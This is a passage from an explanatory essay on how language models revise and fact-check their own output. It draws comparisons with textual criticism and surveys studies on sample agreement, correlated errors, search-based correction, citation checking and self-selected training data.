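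Samples that each come from a new conversation are separate drafts, since the model didn't copy any of them from another. But they all come from the same weights, like manuscripts descended from a lost archetype. If the weights strongly favour Graz, it may appear in every sample. If they contain nothing about Marwede's books, the model may invent a different title each time.

Different models have different weights, but their developers train them on much of the same web text. An outsider can look for shared peculiarities to estimate how closely two models are related, as an editor does with manuscripts. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, found such peculiarities in the fictional experts that models invent on request. Several Claude models favoured the name Elena Vasquez, and Claude Sonnet 4 paired her with Marcus Chen in 23% of its answers when asked for two people. Gemini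 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers to requests for one expert. Real people have these names too, but two writers would be unlikely to invent the same pair independently, so a website that presents Vasquez and Chen together as its volcano experts has probably taken them from a Claude model.

### Agreement among samples from one model

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) made testing facts by resampling well known with *SelfCheckGPT*. They had GPT-3 write 238 short biographies and similar articles, then sampled 20 more versions of each. In one form of the test, a language model checks whether each of the other versions supports each sentence of the first. A sentence that few of them support is probably false.

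*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that SelfCheckGPT scored above 93% at detecting inaccurate sentences, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score about 73%, because human annotators found 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate. The gain over guessing is therefore real but smaller than the score suggests.

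Samples can differ in wording and still agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers that mean the same thing before measuring how much they vary. In its simplest form, the measure is

> semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples with meaning i. If ten samples all give Linz as the birthplace, the entropy is 0. If five give Linz, three Graz and two Vienna, it is about 1.03. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the full method separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. A version that ignored meaning scored 0.69.

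Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for errors that change from sample to sample, and warn that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Consistent errors are common. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues (2026) asked models short factual questions three times each. One model said every time that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when he plays football. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same wrong answer at least twice on 59% to 77% of the questions it never got right, depending on the question set. For Llama 3.1 8B, the range was 62% to 67%. These percentages leave out questions that a model got right in only some samples, so they overstate how often errors repeat.

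*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition, requiring all 15 samples to repeat the first answer. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these repeated errors, about the same as guessing, and between 0.82 and 0.92 on the others. Much of that gap follows from the definition, because semantic entropy measures disagreement among samples and these samples all agreed. The comparison of model sizes is more informative. As the Qwen and Llama models grew, errors that varied became much rarer, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that trend continues, checking samples for disagreement will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

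Tests of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, support the same conclusion. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 people who asked models of the GPT-4.1 family each of their questions 50 times. Eighteen of them tested GPT-4.1 itself. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement results. In a similar comparison where the smaller model reasoned step by step, the error rate was 28%, so newer models that reason first may be more reliable. The questions were also multiple-choice with four options, which makes agreement on a wrong answer more likely than it would be for a birthplace or a book title.

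### Why invented references rarely match

Agreement works much better for citations, because a model can invent a title in countless ways. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 citations from ten models and looked for each in three scholarly databases. The table gives the share of titles that matched a real publication.

| How often the title came up | Share that matched |
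|---|---|
| In one of three runs of the same model | 28.6% |
| In two or three runs of the same model | 88.9% |
| From one model only | 16.5% |
| From two models | 87.4% |
| From three or more models | 95.6% |

The contrast may overstate the difference between real and invented works. Naser classed 58.3% of the failed citations as probably real papers with slightly wrong details. Two models that recall a title correctly will write it the same way, but two that misremember it may garble it differently. The test therefore also separates correct titles from garbled titles of real papers.

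A second study suggests that models don't tend to repeat even those invented references that are already in circulation. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 passages from published papers that had cited nonexistent work, removed the citation and asked models to supply it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' titles had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the published inventions, so when the models made something up, it was usually new. Including 19 passages whose original reference was real, 55.4% of all responses were fabricated. Among responses from models released in 2026, 35.3% were.

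Agreement on a title is weak evidence that the rest of the reference is correct. When models in that study named a real paper with a working identifier, they got the list of authors right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually correct and the others were invented.

Five samples about Marwede might therefore expose the invented book if each gives a different title. Like asking who wrote a book, this test can miss an invented title that is an obvious guess, and it can wrongly reject a real book that is obscure. Disagreement between samples is a reason to search for a book, but it doesn't prove that the book doesn't exist.

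### Agreement among different models

A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error.

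Shared errors also weaken majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

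Tan and colleagues' study of repeated errors seems to contradict this. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. But Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and the larger Llama model probably answered many of the questions Qwen missed correctly. Tan and colleagues also used open questions, which allow more possible wrong answers. Two models can therefore share few of their errors overall and still often give the same answer when both are wrong.

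Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

> share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, this overlap rises to 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the overlap to 8.2%. Reducing each model's acceptance rate to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.8%.

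The correlations in this example come from tests in which probes read the internal activity of 15 models. Choosing two models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model may therefore help more than one from a different family.

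Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They ask each model separately about two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Similarly, if a model agrees in one conversation that Marwede was born in Linz and in another that she was born in Graz, at least one of those answers is wrong. The method misses the error if the model consistently accepts the wrong city and rejects the right one.

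Adding more models brings diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and found that they carried about as much information as two independent judges. A standard formula shows why. If n judges have an average correlation ρ, they are worth

> n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even a thousand would be worth only 2.3.

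Correlations between pairs of models don't show how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. A vote can only choose an answer that some model gave, so no vote could have scored above 94.8% on the 330 problems. With just 17 shared failures, the size of the gap between 5.2% and 2.3% is uncertain, and a few mistakes in the answer key would explain part of it. These 17 problems are like the siege of a hundred years, where every copy an editor compares has the same mistake.

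### When the family tree breaks down

The tree of the chronicle assumes that each scribe copied from one manuscript. Many scribes used two, a practice editors call contamination. The scribe of P66, for example, checked his work against a second copy. Suppose the scribe of D had also consulted B and changed Linz to Graz. D would still lack the misplaced leaf, so it would look independent of B, and two branches would now have Graz and only one Linz.

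Contamination can also make copies share errors in ways that no tree can explain. For example, copies A and B may share one mistake, and B and C another. The German philologist Paul Maas wrote that there was no remedy for contamination. Many editors now work out how the copies are related passage by passage instead of relying on one tree for the whole book.

Language models are probably more contaminated than most manuscripts, because developers train them on web pages that other models may have written. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records on Zenodo, a research repository, that were labelled as published in two nonexistent journals. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. On another site, one paper listed both her and Aris Thorne, the name that Gemini tends to use. Nobody has shown that later models learned these names from such records. If they did, several models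 could all describe Vasquez as a scientist because they were trained on one model's inventions.

The French medievalist Joseph Bédier had a different objection to family trees. While editing an Old French poem, the *Lai de l'Ombre*, he noticed that nearly all the trees his colleagues drew had exactly two branches. When two branches disagree there is no majority, so the editor can choose the reading he prefers. Bédier suspected that editors drew such trees without realising why. He recommended choosing one good manuscript and printing it with few changes. Later scholars have mostly taken his argument as a call for caution, partly because the loss of manuscripts can also leave a tree with two branches.

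The Colombian law test gives some support to Bédier's alternative, since the best single model beat the vote. But the researchers needed an answer key to identify that model. Without one, a user has to rely on a model's record on other questions, much as an editor judges a manuscript by the passages where the right reading is clear.

### Finding the middle of six paraphrases

Aguilar-Canto, Espinosa-Juárez and Calvo (2025), in *Simulating Complex Immediate Textual Variation with Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 100 invented news items, and six other models paraphrased them. A program turned each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The researchers then calculated the median of the paraphrases and scored its similarity to the original, with 1 being a perfect match.

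| Version | Closeness to the original, plain paraphrase | Closeness, slanted rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the versions | 0.961 | 0.980 |
| Llama 3 | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.899 | 0.963 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.895 | 0.981 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.847 | 0.938 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.845 | 0.870 |

For plain paraphrases, the median came closer to the original on average than any single model, although its lead over Llama 3 could be due to chance. When the researchers told three models to make the news sound negative and three to make it sound positive, Phi-4-mini did very slightly better than the median, but this difference could also be due to chance. Phi-4-mini's version was also the best guide to the original in one preliminary example with plain paraphrases. Aguilar-Canto and colleagues connect cases where a single version does best with Bédier's preference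 for one good copy.

The median is a list of numbers, so nobody can read it as a reconstructed text. The scores also measure closeness of meaning, not truth. The experiment suggests that when several models rewrite the same text, errors in different directions partly cancel out, as an editor hopes they will across independent copies. This canceling doesn't help with an error that was already in the original text.

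### A language model that proposes conjectures

When every copy is wrong, an editor has to guess. Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Logion*, built a system that suggests where to look and what to try. They trained a language model on about 70 million words of ancient and medieval Greek to predict a missing word from the words on both sides. For each word in a text, Logion calculates

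> probability of the word in its context ÷ probability of the likeliest word that differs from it by at most one letter

A low ratio of a word's probability to that of a similar-looking word suggests a copying error. If a word has a probability of 0.001 and a word one letter away has a probability of 0.6, the ratio is about 0.002. This comparison keeps the system from flagging every rare word, since most rare words have no likely alternative that looks almost the same.

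To test Logion, the researchers changed one letter in each of 615 paragraphs so that the result was still a word the author used. Logion ranked the altered word as the most suspicious in 556 of them, or 90%, and in 98% of those cases its first suggestion was the original word. It has also found real errors in the works of Michael Psellus, a Byzantine author. Scholars decide which of its suggestions to accept, whereas in a self-revision loop the same model proposes and accepts the changes.

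Real copying errors are harder to detect than random letter changes. Cowen-Breen and colleagues warn that scribes may have simplified a text, so the model could rate the error as more probable than the author's wording. Logion would probably not flag a trivialisation such as *longius* in Lucretius, and a similar system would have no basis for flagging "born in Graz".

### What the source said and what was true

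Even a perfect reconstruction of the chronicle would recover only what its author wrote. If he had heard a false report and placed the siege at Linz when it took place at Graz, the editor would be right to print Linz. The scribe of X would have made the statement true by mistake. To find out where the siege took place, a historian would need other evidence, such as the accounts of the two towns.

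Comparing samples from one model can show which answer it tends to give, and comparing different models can show what their training texts tend to say. Those texts are usually right about a well-documented birthplace, so agreement is decent evidence in that case. But if the answer is a popular misconception, more samples would only make the error look more certain.

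## What lets a revision correct facts?

A second pass can correct a fact only if it differs from the first in a way that bears on that fact. Even a small difference can be enough. A model that wrote "born in Graz" midway through a biography may correctly answer "Linz" when asked only for the birthplace, although it has learned nothing new. A web search can also supply a fact that the weights never stored. Feedback that identifies a wrong statement can help too, even if it doesn't give the right answer.

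### Asking about each claim separately

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a revision procedure around separate questions. It uses no search:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test its claims. For a list of politicians born in New York, one question was "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
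3. It answers the questions.
4. It rewrites the draft using the answers.

In the simplest version, the model writes questions about the draft's facts and answers them together, with the draft still in its context. It tends to copy the draft's mistakes, because text that already contains a wrong answer makes the same answer more probable. A stricter version puts each question in its own prompt without the draft, so the model has to recall the fact again. A review in a new session hides less, because the reviewer still reads the draft. The strictest version also has the model compare each answer with the draft and note whether they agree.

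Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the procedure on biographies by Llama 65B, which they scored with the automatic version of FActScore:

| Version | Supported claims | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Each question answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Answered separately, then compared with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

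These averages imply that the strictest version cut the unsupported claims in a biography from about 7.3 to 3.5 and the supported ones from about 9.3 to 8.8. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from removing unsupported claims.

On 56 questions that asked for lists of names, such as politicians born in Boston, revision raised the share of correct names from 17% to 36%. It reduced the number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the number of correct ones from 0.59 to 0.38. When the model was asked separate questions to check the names, it answered about 70% correctly, compared with 17% of the names in its original lists, though checking a name is easier than coming up with one.

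Open questions also led to slightly better precision than yes/no questions on a harder set of lists (22% compared with 19%). In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained, so "Where was Marwede born?" is a better check than "Was Marwede born in Graz?"

These results are from 2023, and current models that reason before answering may already generate such questions. The method still depends on what the model learned in training. In the original test, PerplexityAI, which searched the web, did better on the rarest facts.

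### Turning claims into searches

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) uses Google's language model PaLM to check finished passages against the web. In one worked example, the passage claims that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. PaLM writes questions that cover the passage, including how often nostrils switch. For each question, a search engine returns five pages, and a ranking program picks the most relevant four-sentence excerpt. PaLM then writes out what the passage and the excerpt each imply about the question. If these conflict, it identifies the wrong words and changes only those, here replacing 45 minutes with 2 hours.

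The comparison step prevents some unwarranted edits. One passage said that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. A retrieved page described ships' ballast water as a common route for invasive species in general but didn't mention the starfish. Without the comparison step, the system changed the passage to say that ballast water had brought the starfish.

An editor could get perfect support for a text by replacing it with a copy of the source. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the original survived:

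> preservation = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the original)

The lowest possible score is zero, and a revision also scores zero if human judges find that it changed the passage's purpose. To keep edits local, the system rejects any that change more than 50 characters or more than half of the text.

In PaLM's answers to factual questions, revision raised the share of sentences that the evidence fully supported from 35.4% to 43.4%, and 90% of the passages kept their original intent. An older editing program, EFEC, raised the share to 48.3%, but only 16% of the passages kept their intent. It often cut a whole passage to one sentence, removing correct statements along with wrong ones.

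*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) measured how much search contributes by removing it. ChatGPT answered a question, then went through up to three rounds of searching Google, reading up to 400 characters from the top page, criticising its answer and rewriting it. In another condition, ChatGPT wrote the "evidence" itself instead of searching. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

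| Condition | Ambiguous questions | Trivia | Facts from several articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Revised without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Revised with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| Revised with search, wrong answers only | 69.6 | 80.9 | 44.3 |

Search accounts for most of the gains. In the last row, the model revised only the wrong answers, which requires an answer key and protects every right answer. On the trivia questions, this added 8.0 points, while revising every answer with search added 2.2. If the model fixed about as many answers in both conditions, revising every answer must have lost nearly 6 points by changing right answers to wrong ones.

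### Memory and search compared on long texts

Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) compared revision from memory with revision from retrieved pages on 183 biographies in *FactCorrector*. Their method splits a text into claims and searches for each one. A model judges which passages support or contradict which claims, and a program combines these judgements into a probability that each claim is true. Claims above 0.5 count as true and claims below it as false. A claim without evidence either way stays at 0.5 and counts as unverified. The reviser receives the claims judged false, along with the passages that bear on them, and an instruction to remove unverified claims.

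The table shows how precision, the share of claims that hold up, changed under three methods. The measure is

> relative gain = 2 × (after − before) ÷ (after + before)

A gain of 0.46 means that precision rose to about 1.6 times its previous value, and a gain of −0.28 means that it fell by about a quarter.

| Reviser | From memory | With pages found for the question | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|
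| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | −0.03 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The four revisers worked on biographies that ChatGPT had written, so they weren't correcting their own work. Two improved the biographies from memory, but all four did better with retrieved pages. The results don't show that FactCorrector is better than simpler retrieval, partly because the program that guides its revisions also calculates the scores.

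Revising from memory worked much better on everyday questions from Reddit. It raised Llama's precision from 78% to 95%, and FactCorrector raised it to 97%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included similar discussions.

People also checked 30 of FactCorrector's revisions. The drafts contained an average of 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones. The revisions corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims but lost 27.7% of the right ones. The average revision fixed about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 correct claims, though it may have omitted some of those rather than made them false.

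Correcting claims one at a time can also make a text inconsistent, because one claim may support the next. In one *RARR* example, the system correctly changed the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. *CECOR* (2026) criticises methods that treat errors as independently correctable, because a real error can involve several linked names or dates.

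### Checking invented citations

A citation is easier to check than most claims because databases list most published papers. *CiteAudit* (2026) describes a system that splits a reference into title, authors and other details, searches the web and scholarly databases, and compares the reference with the records it finds to decide whether it is real.

To correct a reference, an editor sometimes needs to know more than whether it is real or fake. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) distinguishes real papers cited with wrong details, references that mix real and invented details, and papers that don't exist. An editor can correct a wrong year from the database record, but an invented paper has no record. The study's system caught 97.1% of the known fabrications in real submissions.

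A checker with a high detection rate may still reject many genuine references. *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that the organisers of ICLR 2026, an AI conference, used an automatic checker and reported a significant rate of false alarms. Human reviewers miss fabrications too. According to the same paper, an audit by the company GPTZero found invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, another AI conference.

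Models can also use a checker while they revise. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested a small tool that opens each cited web address and, if the page is missing, looks for an archived copy in the Wayback Machine. A missing page with no archived copy probably never existed. With the tool, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were still invented, so the 0.6% figure may be too low.

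Access to the link-checking tool wasn't enough. The much smaller GPT-5-nano called it but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented addresses persisted through as many as 14 rounds. A working link shows only that a page exists, so someone still has to read the page to see whether it supports the claim. A link checker also can't restore a citation that a research agent dropped during revision.

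### Being told what to fix

A citation checker gives a model both new evidence and the location of the error. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowing the faults helps. They collected 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, such as whether an essay identifies the main phenomenon in a passage. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and an answer passed only if it satisfied every item.

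Each model wrote an answer and had up to four chances to revise it. In one condition it got no guidance, and in another it was told after each attempt which checklist items it had failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Last version, no guidance | Last version, told the failed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
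| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

The strong models could make most of the corrections but rarely found the faults unaided. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini the whole checklist without saying which items it had failed, its score still reached 75.8%. When models received half of the checklist, they mostly fixed the faults that half covered and left the others. Pointing out one error in a biography therefore probably won't lead the model to find the rest.

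The contrast probably overstates how bad models are at finding factual errors. Some checklist items may describe what the examiner wanted rather than a mistake any careful reader would notice. Lee and colleagues also created most checklists from reference answers, so an item could reveal part of the solution. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The unguided results also varied by field, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points on law, for example.

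In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report results that seem less encouraging. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer, plus a full solution where available, and asked it to explain what was wrong with another model's attempt. A program hid the correct answer if it appeared in the explanation. The other model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then retried only the questions it had got wrong, up to ten times.

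Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the score a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below that score, a gap of about five to seven problems out of only 30. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the gap was 3% to 8%.

Neither a model's confidence in its first answer nor its familiarity with the topic explained the gap. On multiple-choice questions, models often chose the same one or two options again after being told those options were wrong. Jiang and colleagues also generated 25 answers at a time and discarded any the model had already tried. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

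The two studies are compatible. Both found that feedback produces large gains, and GPT-5 also stopped well short of a perfect score on *RefineBench*. But a checklist item in *RefineBench* can describe what the answer should contain, whereas Jiang and colleagues hid the answer, so the model had to work it out. A model can often do that for a mathematics problem but not for a question of fact.

Jiang and colleagues attribute 72% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's remaining errors on TriviaQA to resistance to feedback. That label may not fit some of them, because a hint can't supply a name the model is unable to recall. GPT-4 could use feedback to correct the Yoruba sentence about the mice partly because it still had the original sentence.

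The most useful feedback on a fact therefore includes the fact and its source. In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revised summaries of long documents this way. For each error, the reviser received a question, the summary's answer and the document's answer. Consistency with the document improved by up to 47%. The largest gain was on summaries that started out poor, and the same program wrote the feedback and produced the scores.

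### Removing or weakening a claim

When a search finds no evidence for a claim, the best correction is sometimes to delete it. RARR tends to keep such claims, while FactCorrector removes them. Which is better depends on how likely the search was to find evidence if the claim were true. Library catalogues list most published books, so a book missing from all of them probably doesn't exist. Few websites record which plants a botanist liked best, so finding nothing about that is only weak evidence against the claim.

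Because precision ignores what a text leaves out, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also use a measure of recall. If a text makes S supported claims and a text of normal length makes K claims, then

> recall = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1
>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose K is 10 for a short biography such as Marwede's:

| Version | True claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
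|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier revision | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Book deleted | 5 of 6 | 83% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Book deleted, Graz changed to Linz | 6 of 6 | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| "She was a botanist." | 1 of 1 | 100% | 10% | 18% |

Deleting the invented book doesn't lower recall, because none of the claims about it were true, but deleting everything except her profession lowers it a lot. Like precision, F1 gives every claim the same weight, so a model could raise its score by adding obvious truths. A list of points that the text must cover, like those Chen and colleagues used for research reports, avoids this.

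A reviser can also make a claim less specific. "Born in Austria" is true whether Marwede was born in Graz or Linz. Huang describes a method called conformal factuality, which scores the claims in a draft and makes the text less specific to reduce the risk of error. He warns that a text can meet its accuracy target and still be uninformative.

Hedging a claim helps only if the hedge describes real evidence, as in "one obituary gives her birthplace as Graz" when that obituary exists. Later rewrites often remove hedges, so it is safer to add them after the prose is finished.

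### How searches go wrong

A reviser can follow a source faithfully and still introduce an error. One passage in the *RARR* tests correctly stated that the American drama series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search returned a page promoting the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and the system changed the passage to say the series originally aired there.

The wording of a search can also bias the results towards the draft. Another passage claimed that California produces the most peaches of any US state. Searching for that sentence turned up an article that supported it. Searching for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" turned up a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. Open questions are preferable for the same reason when a model checks a claim from memory.

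Huang notes that pages that agree may not be independent, because they can all derive from one article. One system he reviews, ASTUTE RAG, labels each passage by source so that the model can take this into account. The labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions but lowered it by 0.7 on another, so source labels don't always help a model decide whether to trust a passage.

Searches can also go wrong early. If the first query identifies the wrong person, later queries may return consistent, well-sourced facts about someone else.

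### Revising the Marwede biography

A reviser using these methods could fix the faults in the original biography of Ilse Marwede by checking the facts before polishing the prose, because smoother sentences can make the errors harder to notice.

The reviser starts a new conversation without the draft and asks the model where Marwede was born. The model answers "Linz", but the draft names a different city. This conflict is a reason to search, but it doesn't show which city is right. A record from her university or an obituary could settle it if the other details match well enough to rule out a different Marwede. If good sources disagree, the biography should give both cities and name the sources.

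If a draft says that a professor died in 1931 and retired in 1934, at least one date is wrong, so the reviser looks up each date separately, using queries that don't suggest an answer. An obituary printed in 1931 would show that the retirement date is wrong. If the reviser can't find out when she left her chair, writing that she held it "from 1912" is safer than guessing an end date.

To check the book, the reviser searches library catalogues for the title and for everything under Marwede's name. A general web search is less reliable, since it might find a page copied from a biography written by a model. If the catalogues list only other books by her, the biography can mention one of those, with the details from its record. If they list nothing, the reviser has to delete the whole sentence, because the date, the four editions and the claim that it was her best-known book all describe a book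 that doesn't exist.

A model can fix a clumsy clause without help. An instruction to leave the facts unchanged is useful here because the model has already checked them. After rewording the clause, it compares the claims in the final text with its list of checked claims, in case the rewording altered one.

If the sources confirm Linz and 1931 and the catalogues contain no books by her, the result is:

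> Ilse Marwede, born in Linz, was a botanist who specialised in mosses. She held the chair of botany in Prague from 1912 until her death in 1931.

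## What does a model learn from its own revisions?

The corrected biography of Ilse Marwede would make a good training example, unlike the earlier revision, which has smoother prose but mentions an invented book. A program that scores only the writing could easily give the earlier revision a higher score. Developers train models on text that models have revised, and often use a model to select the texts that are good enough. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the models that do this scoring. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, to filter training examples, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. An error that survives revision can mislead more people in training data than in a single chat, because it can affect the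 next model's answers to all its users.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a self-revision loop to produce training data at Anthropic. They wanted to make a helpful model less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. The first stage worked like this:

1. The model answered a request designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. It criticised its answer, following an instruction drawn at random from a set of 16. One asked it to identify ways in which the answer was harmful, racist or illegal.
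3. It rewrote the answer to remove those faults.
4. It repeated the critique and revision until it had four revisions.
5. The researchers trained another model on the requests and the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers.

This process produced about 730,000 revised answers from 182,831 requests. The new model was trained on those answers, but not on the drafts or critiques that led to them.

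All 16 instructions are about harm, offence or tone, and none is about whether a statement is true. In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, advice that the paper describes as fabricated. The critique is that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, with no mention that the app is made up. The revision removes the app only because it removes all the hacking advice. The instructions would give the model no reason to object to a harmless fabrication, such as an invented book about mosses.

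Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques of its drafts were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. Skipping the critique made little difference for large models. A model can often make an answer harmless by following a general instruction to remove harmful content, but it can't correct a wrong birthplace without knowing the right one.

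In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers under another 16 principles, and its choices helped determine the reward for reinforcement learning. Two of these principles mention honesty, both alongside helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer could add a principle about accuracy, but the model would still have to judge the answers from memory.

### How a flawed judge selects hidden errors

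Xu and colleagues tested what happens when a model chooses its own training examples. Three models translated Yoruba sentences into English, writing up to 32 versions of each and keeping the one they scored highest. The researchers measured only the effect of choosing and didn't train the models on the chosen translations.

Self-bias, the amount by which a model overrates its own work, grew with the number of versions. Llama 2 7B's self-bias rose from 8.75 with one version to 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. DeepSeekMoE's rose from 14.8 to 18.5. Mixtral's fell from 12.4 to 10.1 before rising to 18.5.

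The scale runs from −25 to 0, so a self-bias of 20.9 means that Llama's chosen translations deserved an average score of −20.9 or lower, while Llama gave them an average of at least −4.1. It rated some of the worst possible translations as nearly perfect. The models tested were weak and handled the language badly, and stronger models may judge better. Greater self-bias also doesn't prove that the chosen translations were worse than the others.

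Selection can improve accuracy and still favour errors that the judge misses. Suppose 20% of a model's biographies have no errors, 40% have an error that the judge detects, such as conflicting dates, and 40% have only an error that it misses, such as an invented book. The judge gives full marks to every biography in which it detects no error, and breaks ties at random.

| Drafts to choose from | Chosen draft is correct | Chosen draft has a hidden error | Chosen draft has a visible error |
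|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 32% | 65% | 3% |
| 32 | 33% | 67% | almost 0% |

Accuracy rises from 20% to 33% but can't go higher, however many drafts the model writes. The share of biographies with hidden errors also rises, from 40% to 67%. If a new model learns to imitate the chosen drafts exactly, all its biographies will get this judge's top score, so another round of selection will change nothing.

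A real judge could do worse if it rewards specific detail, because it will then score a biography that names an invented book above one that names no books. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format differs from their training, so a judge trained on mathematics may be unreliable on biographies.

### Training a model to correct its answers

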